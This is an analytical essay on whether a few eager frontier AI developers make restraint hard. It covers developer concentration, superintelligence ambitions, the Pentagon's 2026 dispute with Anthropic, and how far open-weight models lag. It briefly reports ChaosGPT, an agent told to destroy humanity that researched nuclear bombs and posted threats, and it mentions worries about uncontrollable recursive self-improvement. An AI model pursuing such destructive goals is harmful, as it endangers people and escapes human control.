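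For example, suppose a project's true value is −1, and each actor's estimate of it is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One actor deciding alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the chance of going ahead would be 3%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommended that people who can act alone should give weight to the doubts of others who could have acted and did not.

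The physicist Leo Szilard asked for something similar in early 1939, when he urged colleagues not to publish measurements that might show how to start a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, which was enough to defeat the attempt. The team published, American physicists followed, and in April German scientists alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb. Even so, almost all American physicists agreed to keep such results secret the next year, when Europe was at war.

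### Willing people without the means

The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but AI developers watch one another. If ten developers always copied the same leader, the chance that any of them went ahead would stay at 5%. Copying can also lead developers to rush, as when ChatGPT's success pushed Google into releasing Bard.

Most people willing to build autonomous systems also can't build much themselves. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer took Auto-GPT, free software that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The agent, called ChaosGPT, looked up powerful nuclear bombs and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing else. A similar stunt with a much better model could do real damage, but the programmer would still depend on a model someone else had trained.

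The number of actors who could build autonomous systems depends on whether they need to train a frontier model themselves. Thousands of programmers can turn a downloaded model into an agent, but only about a dozen organisations have the resources to train a frontier model or could plausibly assemble them.

| Where | Who | Compute and funding |
|---|---|---|
| United States, at the frontier | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
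| United States, rich enough to compete | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Large data centres and other businesses or backers to pay for them |
| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Z.ai | Plenty of money at the largest firms, but too few advanced chips |
| Elsewhere | Mistral in France, a public consortium in Switzerland | Far less compute, and no frontier models |

This count involves some judgement. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) among the main publishers of open-weight models, but a company can train a good model without being able to afford the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how the Swiss consortium used public supercomputers and released its model's weights, data and training code. This was a real achievement, but not an attempt to build a frontier model. In 2025 Epoch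 AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%.

Money alone doesn't put a company in the lead. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Meta expects $135–145 billion of capital spending this year, mostly because of AI. It also paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, now runs Meta's AI research. Yet Meta's models are still behind those of the three leaders.

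### What the builders say they want

For several of these organisations 5% is far too low, because they say they are trying to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the company's ultimate goal in September 2025. A month later Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meta calls its research division Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in January 2026 to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence".

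None of the companies has reached these aims. Announcing them helps a company recruit and raise money, so spending is better evidence of intent. Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

Wang published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang wrote that models would clearly become intelligent enough "to automate all of AI research" and that what remained was know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He found it equally hard to imagine them controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are (quoted in Giella,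 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

Wang was predicting what models would be able to do, and his evidence came from a rival's model. He also rejected the determined-actor claim, or at least its fatalism, calling it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and worry only about making it safe. As proof that leaders can choose differently, he cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and Zuckerberg's wish for most computing power to go to customers rather than to self-improving AI. Both choices would slow Meta if it kept to them, but it was increasing its spending at the same time. Within hours, lawmakers in Washington were quoting the essay in support of a ban, according to Faisal (2026) in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*.

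### Reasons to build without customers

Some developers would keep building even with little prospect of sales. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, whose stated plan was to make one product, a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had given it about $3 billion, although it had nothing to sell. Liang Wenfeng funded the Chinese developer DeepSeek with his hedge fund's profits. He said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was.

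Elon Musk has expressed an attitude close to that of Simon, the commenter who would have built the machine "and damn the consequences". Musk said in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". On the day of Wang's warning, Musk was promoting plans for superintelligence at SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

Even an enormous personal fortune could not fund frontier AI development for long. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. Someone with $100 billion in cash could match that for two and a half years, or for about 13 months if the spending quadrupled each year, as Anthropic's compute spending has. Very few people own that much, and they hold most of it in shares that would fall in price if they tried to sell them all.

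Controlling a profitable company is more useful for building autonomous systems than having a private fortune. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't overrule him, and advertising funds its research whether or not anybody buys its AI. In 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Investors and customers can restrain someone in his position only by damaging a business that has little to do with superintelligence.

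Governments want AI for power over their rivals. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, says in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it is becoming "an AI-first fighting force". Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, wants "absolute decision superiority". However, the Pentagon is not an important source of money for frontier developers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with it was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 0.15% of the company's revenue at its current rate. The government influences developers mainly through its power to punish or compel suppliers, which it tried to use on Anthropic in 2026.

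### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, and in January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

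Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let Anthropic's models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but his objection to autonomous weapons was more limited. He wrote that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets on their own, but that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to help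 make the models more reliable. Anthropic was therefore objecting to the timing and the lack of safeguards, and had not ruled the weapons out permanently.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove people from decisions about targets, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). It argued that elected leaders and their officials should make military decisions, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over them. In a memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also complained that one of its executives had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's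 president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company and designated it a risk under two laws.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August the California court struck down one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

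In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motives were irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

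The Pentagon easily found replacements for Anthropic. xAI had agreed to classified work days before the deadline, and OpenAI announced a deal hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keeps some of its staff involved, which gives it more technical control than Anthropic had.

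But OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", and it bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can be interpreted broadly. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen its restrictions.

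On 1 May, nine weeks after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Warren complained that Reflection had yet to release any model publicly, and that the Pentagon had not disclosed the terms. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell how many of the eight obtained limits like OpenAI's.

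This is much like the situation Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described. Several companies judged whether their AI was ready for unrestricted military work, and the Pentagon needed only the most willing one to agree. Not all of the companies' staff agreed with their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the Pentagon, and may have helped OpenAI get its three limits into writing, but it did not keep AI out of the military. By Anthropic's account, the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which gives other developers a strong reason not to refuse too.

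### How long a lead lasts

A refusal has more effect when nobody else can offer an equally good model, but leads at the frontier are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores by the best public closed models. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Mozilla found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they could complete. By its estimates, that length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That probably won't happen, because open-weight developers will have less to copy as the gap closes.

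The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April, then by about November anyone could have downloaded a model equally good at finding software flaws. All these figures probably understate the gap, because they leave out the stronger models that leading developers have not released.

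The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies with access to chips. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot relied on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which new American licensing rules now cover. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost those chips entirely. If each of its models came out three months behind the leaders, Moonshot would be six months behind on average with six months between releases, and nine months behind with a year between them. This assumes Moonshot could still get as close each time with fewer chips, so the real delay would probably be longer.

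How long an outsider has to wait therefore depends mostly on whether somebody else does the training.

| What an outsider wants to do | Likely wait |
|---|---|
| Run a model as good as today's best public one | About 3 months, or 6 if only American developers publish |
| Run a model as good at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Train a model as good as today's best on 16 chips | About 2 to 8 years, if training keeps getting cheaper at the rates Barnett cites |
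| Train the best model in the world | No set time, because the outsider needs a frontier budget |

### Few builders, but eager ones

The small number of capable builders could make restraint easier. A government that wanted to stop frontier training would have to watch about a dozen organisations and their chip suppliers rather than millions of programmers. If each organisation independently had a 5% chance of defying a ban, the chance that at least one did would be 14% for the three leaders and 49% for all 13 American and Chinese organisations in the table.

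But training a frontier model takes years of work and billions of dollars, so the organisations that manage it tend to be the ones that wanted it most. If each of the three leaders independently had a 50% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 88%.

Someone can want to build superintelligence and still accept a limit that applies to everyone. Amodei and Altman have both proposed such a limit. A binding limit would do less to change the mind of a builder who wants to see superintelligence whatever happens, or of a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

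Concentration therefore helps a government that can compel the builders much more than a campaigner who can only ask them. The American government has that power over the three leaders, but used it against Anthropic to remove limits on AI. If it forced all three to stop, Chinese developers a few months behind could keep going, though more slowly. To hold them back too, it would need China's agreement or much tighter control of their chips.
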